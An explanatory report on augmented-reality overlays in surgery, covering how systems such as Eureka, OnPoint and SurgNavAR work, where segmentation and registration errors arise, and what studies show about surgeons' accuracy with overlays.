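# Human Oversight and Handover in AI-Assisted Surgery: How Augmented-Reality Overlays Affect Surgeons' Decisions and Records

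## What do these systems show the surgeon?

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-made images to the surgeon's view of an operation, either on a headset or on a screen that shows live video. Research on its use in surgery goes back to the 1990s. Most of the added images have come from scans, typically a CT scan made before the operation. In a newer group of systems, software analyses live video from a camera inside the patient, labels parts of the picture as nerve, vessel or connective tissue, and colours them on the screen while the surgeon operates.

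Eureka, made by the Tokyo company Anaut, belongs to the newer group. On 4 June 2026 Kapil Sahnan, a colorectal surgeon at St Mark's Hospital in London, used it while removing part of the bowel of a woman in her sixties with inflammatory bowel disease. Eureka might show nerves in green and connective tissue in turquoise, and the surgeon can keep the colour constant or make it pulse, according to the hospital's own account, London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon*. Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* (2026), a Press Association story, called the operation the first use in the UK and the first in surgery outside Japan. The UK claim is slightly doubtful, because three weeks later the hospital's charity, St Mark's Hospital Foundation, wrote only of "one of the first" UK teams in *St Mark's Hospital hosts major milestone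 for surgical innovation* (2026). The charity placed the official UK launch at a congress in Portsmouth, where another surgeon, Jim Khan, used Eureka in live robotic surgery.

Eureka works with keyhole and robotic surgery, in which the surgeon already operates from a camera picture. A cable carries that picture to a workstation, which sends a coloured copy to a monitor in the operating theatre. When the product came out, Anaut (2024) described this as a second monitor, separate from the main surgical display. The system needs no network connection or scan of the patient, according to Anaut's *Product Catalog* (2025). The version in that catalogue, Eureka α, marks only the loose connective tissue between organs, in operations on the stomach, the large bowel and groin hernias. Surgeons look for this layer because they can separate organs along it safely. The tint varies from pixel to pixel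 with the software's confidence. The user can pick from 18 colours, change the transparency, make the marks blink or turn them off.

Anaut's catalogue did not include nerves in early 2025, so the London reports describe a version that covers more structures. The company says it keeps adding structures and procedures. Neither the NHS trust nor the charity says what regulatory basis St Mark's had for using the system.

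### Some terms

An overlay is a mark, outline, colour or 3D model drawn on the surgeon's view. An interpretation is a software-generated claim about what an image shows. On Eureka's screen, the turquoise patch is the overlay, and the claim that those pixels are connective tissue is the interpretation. The distinction matters because a crisp, steady overlay can be based on a false interpretation. The errors that matter most concern critical structures, meaning anatomy the surgeon must not injure, such as a major artery, nerve or duct.

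AR headsets come in two types. An optical see-through headset adds images to the wearer's direct view of the room through glass. A video see-through headset shows the wearer a camera view of the room with the images mixed in. The surgeon still sees the patient if an optical headset goes dark, but may lose sight of the room if a video headset fails.

Mixed reality is AR in which virtual objects stay anchored in real space and the user can manipulate them, but the term is used inconsistently. *The Role of Mixed and Augmented Reality in Medical Visualization* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 313 studies, traces its shift from an umbrella term that included AR to its present sense of a more capable form of AR. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared Brainlab's "Mixed Reality Spine Navigation" under the heading "Augmented Reality Stereotaxic Instrument". From here on,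 "AR" refers to both.

Zou and colleagues also distinguish between content shown on the patient, beside the anatomy, and elsewhere in the room. A 3D model floating next to the operating table can misinform a surgeon, but only a model laid over the body can also mark the wrong spot on it.

### Four kinds of display

The content of a display is a better guide than its hardware to what a surgeon has to take on trust, because the same headset can show a plain video feed or a prediction. That content can be existing images moved to a new place, a 3D model aligned with the body, an interpretation of the live picture, or a warning or recommendation.

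Moving existing images to another display is the most modest of these. SportSuite Vision, Stryker's software for the Apple Vision Pro, shows the camera picture and scans from hip arthroscopy on a video see-through headset. FDA (2026) authorised it on 17 July, and Stryker (2026) announced the first operation with it, at Duke Health, on 1 September. The surgeon trusts that the picture is current, undistorted, complete and from the right patient, but she still has to work out whether the tissue in it is a nerve. The headset can also relay the output of other analysis software, in which case she relies on that output too.

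A surgeon has to place more trust in a model when it is aligned with the patient's body. The OnPoint Augmented Reality Spine System is for spinal operations such as placing screws in the vertebrae. It has an optical see-through headset, a tracking camera, a rigid reference point on the patient's spine or pelvis, and adapters that make the surgeon's instruments trackable. Software aligns the patient's CT images with the body on the table, a step called registration. The headset can then show where a tracked instrument is in relation to the scan. According to FDA (2024), the display includes flat views of the scan, an optional screen of virtual anatomy, targeting graphics, and numbers that include the instrument's deviation from the plan.

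The surgeon cannot fully see any link in that chain for herself. The scan has to match the spine as it now lies, the registration has to be right, and the reference point must not have shifted since. Bone helps because it keeps its shape better than bowel or liver. Even so, the FDA's indications for OnPoint include a warning that the virtual display "should not be relied upon solely for absolute positional information", and a requirement that the surgeon use the 3D picture together with the flat views of the scan.

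The FDA first cleared OnPoint on 8 September 2023, according to RegDataLab's *510(k) K231284*, and cleared a modified version in August 2024. Both clearances came through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA finds a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That finding does not show that patients do better with the device. OnPoint Surgical's *First Augmented Reality Guided Spine Surgery with OnPoint AR Navigation* (2026), a company release of 30 November, reports that two surgeons from the University of California, Los Angeles used OnPoint to revise an earlier spinal fusion. The release also describes two AI additions that the FDA has not cleared. One would register an MRI scan made before surgery to X-ray images taken during it. The other would generate CT-like images of the spine without an extra CT scan. With the second, the displayed bone surface would be partly a prediction,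 so the surgeon would have to trust the AI-generated anatomy as well as its position.

The same kind of display has been on the American market for some years. Bryant (2019), in *FDA greenlights Augmedics’ AR system for spinal surgery*, reported the clearance of an earlier spine headset. Navigation systems such as TruDi, used in sinus surgery, depend on a similar match between scan and patient. Some systems now also use AI to build the models. Becker's Spine Review's *FDA clears Smith+Nephew’s AI-powered arthroscopy platform* describes TESSA, which uses cloud-based AI to build a 3D model of the knee from a scan and lays it over live arthroscopic video. Its first authorised use, announced in July 2026, is to help place the tunnel in the thigh bone for a new cruciate ligament.

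A live interpretation such as Eureka's does not depend on an earlier scan that may be out of date, or on registration that may slip. The surgeon does have to trust that the coloured tissue is what the colour stands for. She also has to know what the absence of colour means, which is easier to forget. The 2025 version of Eureka α would leave a nerve in plain view uncoloured, because nerves were outside its task. A surgeon who did not know this might read the uncoloured area as "nothing here" rather than "not assessed".

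Japan's health ministry approved Eureka α on 12 April 2024, and *手術支援AIによる臨床現場の課題に対する改善効果の定量化・経済価値分析* (2026), from Japan's medical research agency, AMED, lists it as a Class II device. The Japanese regulator's page for this type of product, PMDA's *主たる一般的名称 手術用画像認識支援プログラム*, names three other programs, two from Jmees and one from LPixel. As of May 2026, Anaut was raising money to pursue an FDA authorisation and a European CE mark, according to PR Times' *Surgical AI Startup Anaut Raises Series B Funding to Accelerate Global Expansion* (2026), which implies that it then had neither. St Mark's is one of the sites helping to evaluate the system, and Sahnan said that work was under way to "genuinely prove" an advantage. Another London group has taken live marking into a trial in pituitary surgery.

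The last kind of display suggests what the surgeon might do about what is in the picture. Janus AI, a prototype from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is a mild case. Bardsley (2026), in *UAE researchers win award for AI tool that helps surgeons during operations*, describes it as real-time visual guidance drawn from footage of past robotic operations. The software matches the current stage of an operation to its library and shows up to three 30-second clips of other surgeons at the same stage, so the surgeon can compare approaches and choose the next step. The surgeon trusts that the match is right and that the clips are worth imitating, which depends on who chose the library and how those patients fared. UA.News' *UAE team wins award for AI for robotic surgery* reports that Janus AI is not ready for real operations and still needs regulatory approval.

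An overlay could give more direct advice by colouring the zones where cutting is safe or dangerous. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) includes such "go/no-go zones", for gallbladder removal, in its survey of AI models for surgery. Eureka also colours tissue, but it does so to identify anatomy, such as connective tissue. Marking where to cut also involves a judgement about risk that the surgeon would otherwise have made herself.

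Real products can fall into more than one of these categories. OnPoint's read-out of deviation from the plan is close to a warning. The voice-controlled "AI co-pilot" from Mantyx, a Belgian company, mostly just fetches scans for a surgeon at a robotic console, but it also selects images to suit the stage of the operation, which depends on a judgement about what matters at that point. The co-pilot has supported a real operation but needs further validation and certification before wider clinical use, according to Gündem Kıbrıs' *Belçika’da ameliyatta ses kontrollü yapay zeka asistanı kullanıldı*.

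Permission to sell a system is also weak evidence that it is widely used. *Evolving surgical teams* judges that AI has had limited impact on surgery so far, and attributes this to models trained on too few cases, often only dozens. Anaut is an exception in this respect, having trained Eureka on thousands of annotated videos. Some surgeons in the United States can now use an aligned model of the spine in ordinary practice, and some in Japan can use a live tint on connective tissue. Eureka is under evaluation in London, and Janus AI is a prototype.

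### What the surgeon controls

Developers tend to describe these systems as assistance. Pieter De Backer of Mantyx, in Sabah's *Belçika'da bir ilk* (2026), calls the co-pilot an assistant that does not take the surgeon's place. In *手術支援AIによるリアルタイム解析の可能性*, 下宮 (2026), an Anaut employee, compares Eureka to driver assistance in a car, saying it offers reference information at important moments and does not replace the doctor's judgement. This is correct as far as the surgeon's hands are concerned, since none of the displays described above moves an instrument.

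Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *【ゼロエミイノベ】評価書（概要版） R7上期 アナウト* (2025), on Anaut's project, divides the surgeon's work into visual recognition, judgement and, last, the handling of instruments. An overlay affects recognition, and whatever it changes there also affects the cut. Suppose a surgeon is freeing a length of bowel when a green line appears along the tissue she was about to divide, and she moves the cut a few millimetres. Nobody forced her to move it, but the new position came from the line. If the line is right, she has spared a nerve, but if the nerve runs where she is now cutting, she has injured it even though she controlled the instruments throughout.

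Anaut's account of its product supports this reading. The article that likens Eureka to driver assistance also presents real-time analysis as a way to fill the gap between "visible" and "understood". In its catalogue, the company offers support for the surgeon's judgement and a new sense of reassurance. Anaut (2026) describes its longer-term aim as going beyond support for recognition to intelligence that guides decisions. If the software fills that gap, it is hard to maintain that the surgeon's judgement stays the same.

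Surgeons have long acted on things they cannot verify by eye. They operate from X-rays and change course based on a pathologist's opinion of a tissue sample, so reliance is not in itself new or improper. But a surgeon knows that the pathologist is giving an opinion, and she can question it. A tint on the video appears within the image of the tissue, so she can easily mistake it for part of the tissue.

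The overlay is also hardest to check where it is most useful, when it marks structures the surgeon cannot see. Sahnan said that Eureka points out "the hidden structures which perhaps you can't see". The surgeon cannot check whether the green line marks a hidden nerve correctly by looking harder at the screen. She can rely on her knowledge of where the nerve usually runs, dissect more slowly, turn the overlay off or ask a colleague. All of these take time, and she will do them only if she has some reason to doubt the mark.

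Human oversight therefore has to mean that the person at the controls can actually understand, question, ignore and stop the system while it is in use. Eureka's off switch lets the surgeon stop it. To understand and question it, the surgeon needs to know what the software marks, how often it is wrong, and what the tissue looks like without the colour.

"Handover" has two meanings in AI-assisted surgery. Handover of control happens when the surgeon switches between operating with the system's help and operating without it, as when a display fails halfway through a dissection. Clinical handover happens when one clinician or team passes information and responsibility for a patient to the next. One operation can involve both. If the overlay failed and the surgeon finished without it, the team that takes over the patient may need to know which part of the dissection she did with its help.

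*Evolving surgical teams* notes that the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still responsible for the patient's safety, and warns that decisions produced by an AI model could leave a team confused about who is "in charge". A surgeon may therefore be responsible for a judgement that a display helped her form. Whether this is fair depends on whether she could realistically have noticed that the display was wrong and continued without it.

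## How does an image become an overlay, and where do errors enter?

Whether a surgeon could have noticed an error in an overlay depends a good deal on how the overlay was made. Live interpretation, such as Eureka's, uses the colours and textures of the video to estimate what each pixel shows, and it mostly goes wrong by mislabelling tissue or failing to label it. With a registered model, like the one in OnPoint's headset, the system calculates where a scan belongs in the room, and errors tend to be in the position of structures rather than their names.

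### From video to coloured tissue

Preparing software to interpret live video starts long before the operation. Annotators, ideally surgeons who know the procedure, go through frames from recordings of old operations and outline whatever the software should find. Those outlines are the software's only definition of "nerve" or "connective tissue". Loose connective tissue has no sharp border, so two experienced surgeons can outline it differently even when both are careful. Where a nerve dips under fat, an annotator can stop where it disappears from view or continue along the course she knows it must take. If the annotators stopped, a gap in the overlay may later mean only that something is covering the nerve.

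A neural network, which is a very large adjustable formula, then learns from the outlined frames to assign each pixel to a structure or to the background, a task called segmentation. During training, developers run frames through the network, compare its output with the annotators' outlines and adjust the formula to reduce the difference. For each pixel, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, which developers treat as the probability that the pixel belongs to the structure. These numbers may not be accurate probabilities. If 1,000 pixels score 0.9 and only 700 of them are nerve, the network is overconfident. Developers can discover this only by checking the scores against annotated frames not used in training.

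A threshold turns the scores into a mark. Suppose a film of blood lowers the score of one stretch of nerve to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, that stretch stays uncoloured and the green line stops. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 continues the line, but also turns any fat that scored 0.45 green. The developer normally decides which mistake is worse, months before the surgeon meets the patient. Eureka α softens the cut-off by varying its tint with the software's confidence. But below some level of confidence the tint is too faint to notice in a moving picture, so that level also acts as a threshold.

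If the software scored each frame independently, the mark would flicker, so developers smooth the scores over time. For example, a system might average the last ten frames of a video running at 30 frames per second. When a nerve comes into view and its score jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes about five frames, or a sixth of a second, to reach 0.5. When the nerve slips behind a fold of bowel, the mark lingers for about as long. Flicker is annoying, but it is also a sign that the scores are hovering near the threshold, so smoothing it away hides that uncertainty from the surgeon.

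Some systems label a structure and then track it from frame to frame. *Automated multimodel segmentation and tracking for AR-guided open liver surgery* describes a real-time system that does this by combining several AI models and prompting them again as the scene changes. Tracking keeps a label attached to moving tissue, so a wrong label also stays attached until something triggers relabelling.

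The last step is drawing the overlay. After thresholding, a pixel that scored 0.51 and one that scored 0.99 can get the same solid green, and the graphics give any outline around them a sharp edge even if the scores faded gradually.

Unless the developer adds a check, none of these steps tests whether the picture resembles the training videos. If a patient has scars from an earlier operation, or a duct that takes an unusual course, the network still returns a number for every pixel, and the numbers can be high. Smoke or a different make of camera can have a similar effect. Sahnan's patient in London had inflammatory bowel disease, which can thicken tissue and blur the layers between organs. Anaut trained Eureka on thousands of videos, but a surgeon cannot tell from that total how many of them showed a bowel like her patient's.

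### What a Dice score hides

Developers commonly grade segmentation with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the software's mark and the annotators' outline. The score is twice the number of pixels they share, divided by the sum of the number of pixels in the mark and the number in the outline. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Suppose a nerve fills 1,000 pixels, and the overlay covers 900 of them plus 100 pixels outside the nerve. The Dice score is then 2 × 900 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.90, which sounds good. The score would be the same whether the 100 missed pixels formed a thin rim along the whole length of the nerve, where they would hardly matter, or one end of the nerve, just where the surgeon is about to cut.

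Overlays that make different errors can also have the same Dice score, so a developer who reports only Dice has not told the surgeon which errors to expect. An overlay that covers 818 of the nerve's 1,000 pixels and nothing else scores 0.90, as does one that covers all 1,000 and another 222 pixels of surrounding fat. For a nerve the surgeon wants to spare, the second overlay is much safer, since its worst effect is to make her cautious around some fat. For connective tissue that she intends to cut along, an overlay that covers too little is preferable, because the extra colour in one that covers too much may cover tissue she should leave alone.

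Dice also penalizes errors more heavily in thin structures. Shifting a mark sideways by one pixel lowers the score to 0.75 for a nerve four pixels wide but leaves it above 0.99 for an organ 400 pixels wide, so a low score for nerves and a high one for the liver may reflect the same precision. More worryingly, an average can hide complete misses. A network that scores 0.95 on 95 frames and misses the nerve entirely on the other five still averages 0.90, and those five may occur together, when blood covers the field. Frames with no nerve need separate treatment, because Dice is zero if the software marks anything and undefined if it marks nothing. If the developer leaves those frames out, the score does not count green patches on nerve-free tissue as errors.

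All this assumes that the annotators were right. If they mislabeled a strip of connective tissue as a nerve and the network learned to do the same, its error raises the score.

### From scan to a model on the body

The registered model involves more steps, mostly geometric, and a laboratory can measure most of them separately. In *SurgNavAR*, Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for two optical see-through headsets, the HoloLens 2 and the Magic Leap 2. They published both the software and their error measurements.

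An overlay begins with a CT or MRI scan. Someone segments the scan by outlining the bone or tumour, then turns the outline into a surface model made of small polygons. If the outline is a millimetre too wide, the model stays a millimetre too wide through every later step, and a good registration will not reveal the error.

The headset then needs to locate the patient. In SurgNavAR, a flat plate with a printed pattern sits rigidly on or beside the body, and the software works out the plate's position and tilt from how the pattern looks in the headset's camera. A similar plate sits on the pointer that the surgeon uses to touch landmarks. The pointer's tip carries no pattern, so to locate it the user rests the tip in a small pit and swivels the handle while the software solves for the one point that stays still. With the better methods, Thabit and colleagues located the tip to within about 1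 mm. Accuracy also depended on the type of printed pattern. With 5 cm plates on the HoloLens 2, swivelling gave a mean tip error of 1.5 mm with one type and 4.9 mm with another.

Registration comes next. The user touches several landmarks on the patient, and the software finds the rotation and shift that minimise the mean squared distance between them and the same landmarks on the model. In surface matching, the main alternative to using landmarks, the user sweeps a probe, a laser or a depth camera over skin or bone, and the software fits the resulting cloud of points to the model's surface. This is less reliable on a smooth, rounded surface, because the cloud can slide along it and still fit. SurgNavAR also lets the user drag the virtual model into place by hand.

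From then on, the system combines the measured positions to calculate where the model should appear, and the headset draws it there. A small tilt error causes a position error that grows with distance. For example, a tilt error of one degree at the plate becomes a position error of 2.6 mm at the tip of a 150 mm pointer.

### Why a good fit does not prove a good position

After registration, the software can report the fiducial registration error (FRE), which measures how closely the touched landmarks agree with those on the model. A fiducial is any marker or landmark used for the fit. To judge the overlay's accuracy, the surgeon needs the target registration error (TRE), the distance between where the system places a point of interest and where that point really is. The FRE does not measure this distance, though it is easily misread as the accuracy of the overlay. The surgeon can rarely measure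 the TRE in a patient because the target is inside the body.

A standard formula gives the TRE to expect:

TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × (1 + ⅓ Σ d² / f²)

FLE is the fiducial localisation error, the typical (root-mean-square) error in locating a single marker, and N is the number of markers. The sum Σ has three terms, one for each of the perpendicular principal axes through the centre of the markers. In each term, d is the target's distance from that axis and f is the markers' root-mean-square distance from it. The ratio d/f shows how far out the target lies compared with the spread of the markers.

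With an FLE of 1 mm and four markers, a target at the centre of the markers has d = 0 on every axis, so TRE is √(1/4) = 0.5 mm. For a target where each d/f is 2, the three squared ratios add up to 12, a third of which is 4, and TRE becomes √(5/4), or about 1.1 mm. The error more than doubles even though the markers are the same and are touched with the same care. If all the markers are on the forehead, a tumour deep in the head lies well away from their centre.

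The corresponding formula for the fit is FRE² ≈ (1 − 2/N) × FLE². It does not include d, so the fit error does not depend on where the target is. Going from three markers to ten, with FLE still at 1 mm, raises the expected fit error from 0.58 to 0.89 mm, even though the expected error at the centre falls from 0.58 to 0.32 mm. With three markers, the software can twist the model to absorb much of the error in touching them, which makes the fit look better than it is.

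In Thabit and colleagues' measurements on a 3D-printed head, a better fit came with a larger target error. With ten landmarks, large plates and the better pattern, the HoloLens 2 had a fit error of 2.2 mm and a target error of 2.1 mm. A six-landmark arrangement reduced the fit error to 1.4 mm but raised the target error to 2.8 mm. The external tracking system used as the reference showed the same problem more clearly, with a fit error of 0.8 mm from six landmarks and an error of about 2.2 mm at the four landmarks left out of the fit. Choosing the arrangement with the best fit would therefore have meant choosing the one with the largest target error. A five-landmark arrangement did better than the six-landmark one, so the positions of the landmarks evidently mattered as well as their number.

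The formulas tend to underestimate error because they assume that the body is rigid and that the errors at the markers are random and independent. If the patient's skin has slid a few millimetres since the scan and moved all the markers with it, the markers can still match the scan closely while the overlay is misaligned with the anatomy beneath the skin.

### How large the errors are in practice

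Sixteen people, six of them with a medical background, then tried SurgNavAR on model heads and torsos. Matching landmarks gave an average registration error of 2.8 mm. Dragging the virtual model into place by hand gave errors of 6.7 mm on the head and 8.3 mm on the torso, and took longer, at about seven minutes. When participants pushed a pointer into a gelatine-filled head along a planned path, the total error was roughly 2 to 3 mm. Thabit and colleagues consider this accurate enough for a range of operations, but not for work that needs sub-millimetre precision. They present the figures as the system's potential, since none of the models breathed, bled or changed shape.

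Results in patients look similar, but the evidence is weak. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* (Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies of headset navigation in real operations. Twenty-seven of these, with 186 participants in total, reported positional errors, with a weighted mean of 2.58 mm and a range of 0.8 to 13.0 mm. The reviewers graded 51 of the 61 studies as very low certainty, and 37 were case reports or case series. Fifteen studies defined an acceptable error, and all of them met it. I would give this little weight, because a team whose overlay was a centimetre off has less reason to write up the case.

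Angular error deserves as much attention as positional error when the target is deep. The mean angular error in the same review was 1.26°, which shifts the end of a 50 mm path by about 1.1 mm. The worst reported error, 7.3°, shifts it by 6.4 mm.

One further link appears only when a headset lays the model directly over the body, and it is the hardest to measure. *Is Overlain Display a Right Choice for AR Navigation?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this "overlain" display from an adjacent one, which shows the model beside the anatomy. With an adjacent display, the computer aligns the tool with the scan, and their relation is the same whoever wears the headset. An overlain display must also line up with the tissue as the wearer sees it. This is harder to maintain because eyes differ between wearers, the wearer's focus changes during the work, and the headset can shift after calibration.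 For example, if the headset's image appears two metres away and the tissue is half a metre away, a 2 mm sideways slip of the headset moves the mark about 1.5 mm across the tissue, and the software may have no record of the slip.

Ye and colleagues reviewed 60 papers and found a mean difference of about 3 mm between planned and actual paths. One system was off by 8.2 mm on one test object and 10.9 mm on another, and its accuracy varied significantly between users. For comparison, they cite errors of 1.45 mm for a conventional navigation system and just under 2 mm for two commercial headsets. They conclude that overlay displays are unsuitable for large-scale clinical use.

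The reviewers' point about the eyes is sound, and it explains why a figure from one wearer may not hold for another. But their verdict is stronger than their data support. The 3 mm average combines results from phantoms, cadavers and patients, and the reviewers say the studies are too varied for statistical analysis. They also write that the commercial headsets do not use overlain display, but their table lists studies of two of those headsets as using both kinds of display.

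SurgNavAR's needle test is weak evidence about offsets caused by the wearer's eyes. The headset drew both the planned path and a virtual extension of the pointer, so such an offset would have moved both together and mostly cancelled out. A second test was more sensitive to these offsets. Participants drew incision lines on the torso where the overlay showed them, and missed by an average of 3.9 mm with the HoloLens 2 and 3.2 mm with the Magic Leap 2.

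### Late marks and frozen marks

Latency is the delay between an event and its appearance on the display. The resulting error is speed multiplied by delay. If tissue moves at 50 mm per second and the mark arrives 0.1 seconds late, the mark is 50 × 0.1 = 5 mm behind.

How this lag looks depends on the display. Through an optical headset, the surgeon sees the tissue immediately but the mark late, so the mark visibly trails. Birlo, Edwards and colleagues (2022) explain in *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* that in a video see-through headset, the picture and overlay can stay synchronized while both lag behind the real movement. The mark is then on the right tissue, but the surgeon's hands are 5 mm ahead of what she sees. The same is true of processed video on a monitor if the software draws each mark on the frame it came from. If the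 software draws the mark on a newer frame to save time, the mark slides. In all these cases, the error disappears once the movement stops.

*Understanding Effects of Visual Feedback Delay in AR on Fine Motor Surgical Tasks* (2023) compared a HoloLens 2 with an ordinary operating-room monitor at different delays. Both the delay and the type of display affected performance, which was relatively poor at higher delays on the HoloLens. The surgeons were generally well aware of the delay, regardless of how well they performed. Latency is therefore one of the easier errors to detect, although a surgeon who notices that a mark lags may not know by how many millimetres.

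Newer accuracy studies provide less information about delay. Thabit and colleagues measured accuracy on stationary phantoms, and Nicolai and colleagues extracted data on accuracy, usability, operating time and radiation exposure from their 61 studies, but not on delay. A reported error of 2 or 3 mm should therefore be read as the error when nothing is moving.

A delay of a tenth of a second is minor compared with the error that can arise when tracking loses its marker. SurgNavAR then keeps the marker's last known position and relies on the headset's own map of the room. This works while only the surgeon's head moves. If someone tilts the table while the marker is out of view, the model stays where the patient used to be, possibly indefinitely. *Next step trauma and orthopaedic surgery*, a study of a headset prototype for placing nails in the shin bone, reports that strong head movements shifted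 the overlay until the surgeon rescanned the printed codes, and that the system lost track of the nail several times when its codes left the view. All 40 test implantations still ended in a correct position.

### Organs that move and change shape

The calculations so far assume that the patient's anatomy is rigid, which is reasonable for a vertebra but not for a liver. A liver moves with each breath, flattens when gas inflates the abdomen, and changes shape again as the surgeon pulls on it and cuts. Neither SurgNavAR nor conventional navigation can correct for this. *From Surface Digitization to Subsurface Guidance*, a paper on headset guidance for liver surgery, also gives this limitation as a reason for developing a new approach.

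A group in Gothenburg sticks the marker on the organ itself. In Navari Surgical's system for keyhole removal of liver tumours, the surgeon places an adhesive plastic marker, 11 × 11 mm with a QR code, on the surface of the liver, and the software uses it to draw the hidden tumour over the live camera picture. Niclas Kvarnström and Fatuma Shieriye of Sahlgrenska University Hospital performed the first operation with it in June 2026, according to idw's *A bit like Pokémon GO* (2026). Kvarnström told reporters that earlier 3D images could lose accuracy as the organ changed, and that the team had to interrupt the operation for a new ultrasound image, according to UA.News' *First AR-assisted surgery on a human performed in Gothenburg*.

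The sticker solves part of the problem. When the whole liver shifts with a breath, the sticker and overlay move with it. The sticker also gives the software a fixed point on an organ that looks almost the same from different angles, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Non-invasive, effective liver surgery with a new technique*. But it shows the position and tilt of only about one square centimetre of surface. If the liver bends between the sticker and the tumour, the software cannot measure the bend from the camera picture.

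The error also grows with distance from the marker. For a tumour 50 mm directly beneath an 11 mm square sticker, the TRE formula, applied to the sticker's four corners, gives an expected error about seven and a half times as large as at the sticker. This is only a rough guide, because a single camera does not locate corners equally well in every direction, but it shows why a small marker suits shallow tumours better than deep ones.

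The age of the scan matters too, and sources differ on it. The Chalmers article says the overlay uses the scan made before surgery. Syfrah's copy of the trial's registration says the tumour model comes from cone-beam CT, which some operating rooms can do on the table, but does not say when the scan is taken. A patent, *Marker unit for use in ar aided surgery* (Blomé, Bodin and colleagues, 2023), hints that it may be taken during surgery. It describes a marker that combines patterns for the camera with parts that show up on X-ray, in a fixed relation to each other. A scan taken with such a marker already on the liver would show marker and tumour together, in nearly the shape the surgeon is about to operate on. This would remove the landmark-touching step and most of the change since the original scan, but not any change after she starts cutting.

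ICT&health's *3D-technologie maakt verborgen levertumoren zichtbaar* reports that the overlay works only while the marker is in the camera's view. It also cautions that one successful operation does not show that the technique is safer. The trial will include six patients, all with tumours of at most 50 mm that surgeons can remove as a simple wedge, and should finish in February 2027. Pathologists will measure how much healthy tissue surrounds each removed tumour, and the investigators will compare that with the 10 mm margin that the system predicted. This is a better test than checking the fit at the markers, because it measures accuracy at the tumour. However, a margin of 6 mm would not show whether the overlay was off by 4 mm or the surgeon's cut strayed from it.

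### A mark in the right place at the wrong depth

An overlay can mislead on a flat screen even when the tumour is perfectly registered. Hanifati (2025) points out that most research on AR-guided surgery addresses registration and neglects how to display the result, which in liver surgery means showing an object hidden inside another. Colour laid over the video looks painted on the liver's surface, but the tumour is somewhere behind that surface, along the camera's line of sight.

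Suppose a tumour lies 30 mm deep and the camera looks at the surface from 20° off the perpendicular. The coloured patch then appears about 11 mm away from the spot directly above the tumour, and at 45° the gap is 30 mm. A surgeon who cuts straight down through the middle of the patch can miss a small tumour even if the registration is perfect. Moving the camera helps, because the patch slides across the surface as the angle changes, and it slides farther for a deeper tumour.

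Optical headsets add light to the wearer's view but cannot block the view of real objects, so, as Birlo and colleagues note, a virtual object that should be in front does not hide the real things behind it. People normally rely on one object hiding another to judge which is nearer. Without that cue, a model placed deep in the body can seem to float above the skin, or the reverse.

How surgeons act on faulty marks is a matter for experiments, but whether they can see the fault follows largely from where it arose.

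| Error | Where it enters | What appears | Can the surgeon see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | Annotation, network, threshold | A clean mark on the wrong tissue | Often, if the tissue is exposed and she knows it well. Not if it is hidden. |
| Missed structure | Threshold, blood or smoke, a structure outside the software's task | Nothing | Not from the overlay. She has to recognise the structure unaided. |
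| Displaced mark | Registration, tool calibration, headset slip, a deformed organ, viewing angle | The right shape in the wrong place | Yes, next to a visible edge such as exposed bone. Rarely for a buried target. |
| Stale mark | Latency, smoothing, lost tracking | A mark that trails, lingers or stays put | Usually while something is moving. A frozen mark over a still scene looks normal. |
| Unfamiliar anatomy | Training videos without similar patients, or a body that has changed since the scan | An ordinary-looking overlay | Not from the mark. She needs to know that the patient is unusual. |

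## Do overlays help surgeons recognise anatomy and operate better?

An overlay with some of these errors can still be useful, provided it helps the surgeon more often than it misleads her. When the marks are broadly right, people find anatomy more accurately with them, at least on a screen, and trainees seem to gain the most. Two studies also report faster work, one on printed livers and one on patients. Evidence that patients end up better off is scarcer. A review published in September 2026 found no such evidence for gallbladder surgery, where researchers have tested dozens of these systems.

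### Recognition on a screen

Surgeons usually remove a pituitary tumour through the nose, using a camera to guide them as they open the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland. The carotid arteries run close by on either side. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, tested whether software could help people find the sella. At a London neurosurgical hospital, 24 people outlined it on six still images. The software then laid its predicted outline over each drawing, and the participants could change what they had drawn.

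The team used the Dice score, expressed as a percentage, to compare each drawing with an outline agreed by neurosurgeons. The average score rose from 70.7% to 77.5% with the overlay (p < 0.001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if the second round had no effect).

| Group (six people each) | Dice unaided | Dice with overlay | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | +12.8 | 0.020 |
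| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% | +8.1 | < 0.001 |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% | +4.8 | 0.001 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | +1.2 | 0.032 |

Participants also made fewer gross errors with the overlay. They included the centre of the sella in all 144 drawings, up from 136 of 144 without it. They wrongly included less tissue outside the sella as well. Including outside tissue is the more dangerous mistake because it could lead a surgeon to open the bone over an artery.

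Students' drawings became less accurate on about 22% of images and experts' on about 17%. These figures are approximate because participants altered only 76 drawings, but the percentages imply that about 100 scores changed.

Participants always did the overlay round second, straight after the unaided round and on the same image. Some would probably have improved just by looking again, and no group took a second look without the software. Students with the overlay also scored higher than unaided experts, but it is very unlikely that they had learned more pituitary anatomy than consultants within minutes. The software was trained on outlines drawn by the same consensus process that set the correct answers, so anyone who moved their outline closer to the software's could expect a better score. The higher scores show a real gain if the consensus is right, but they partly measure agreement with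 one group of annotators. The researchers also picked frames with little blood or blur, where surgeons need the least help.

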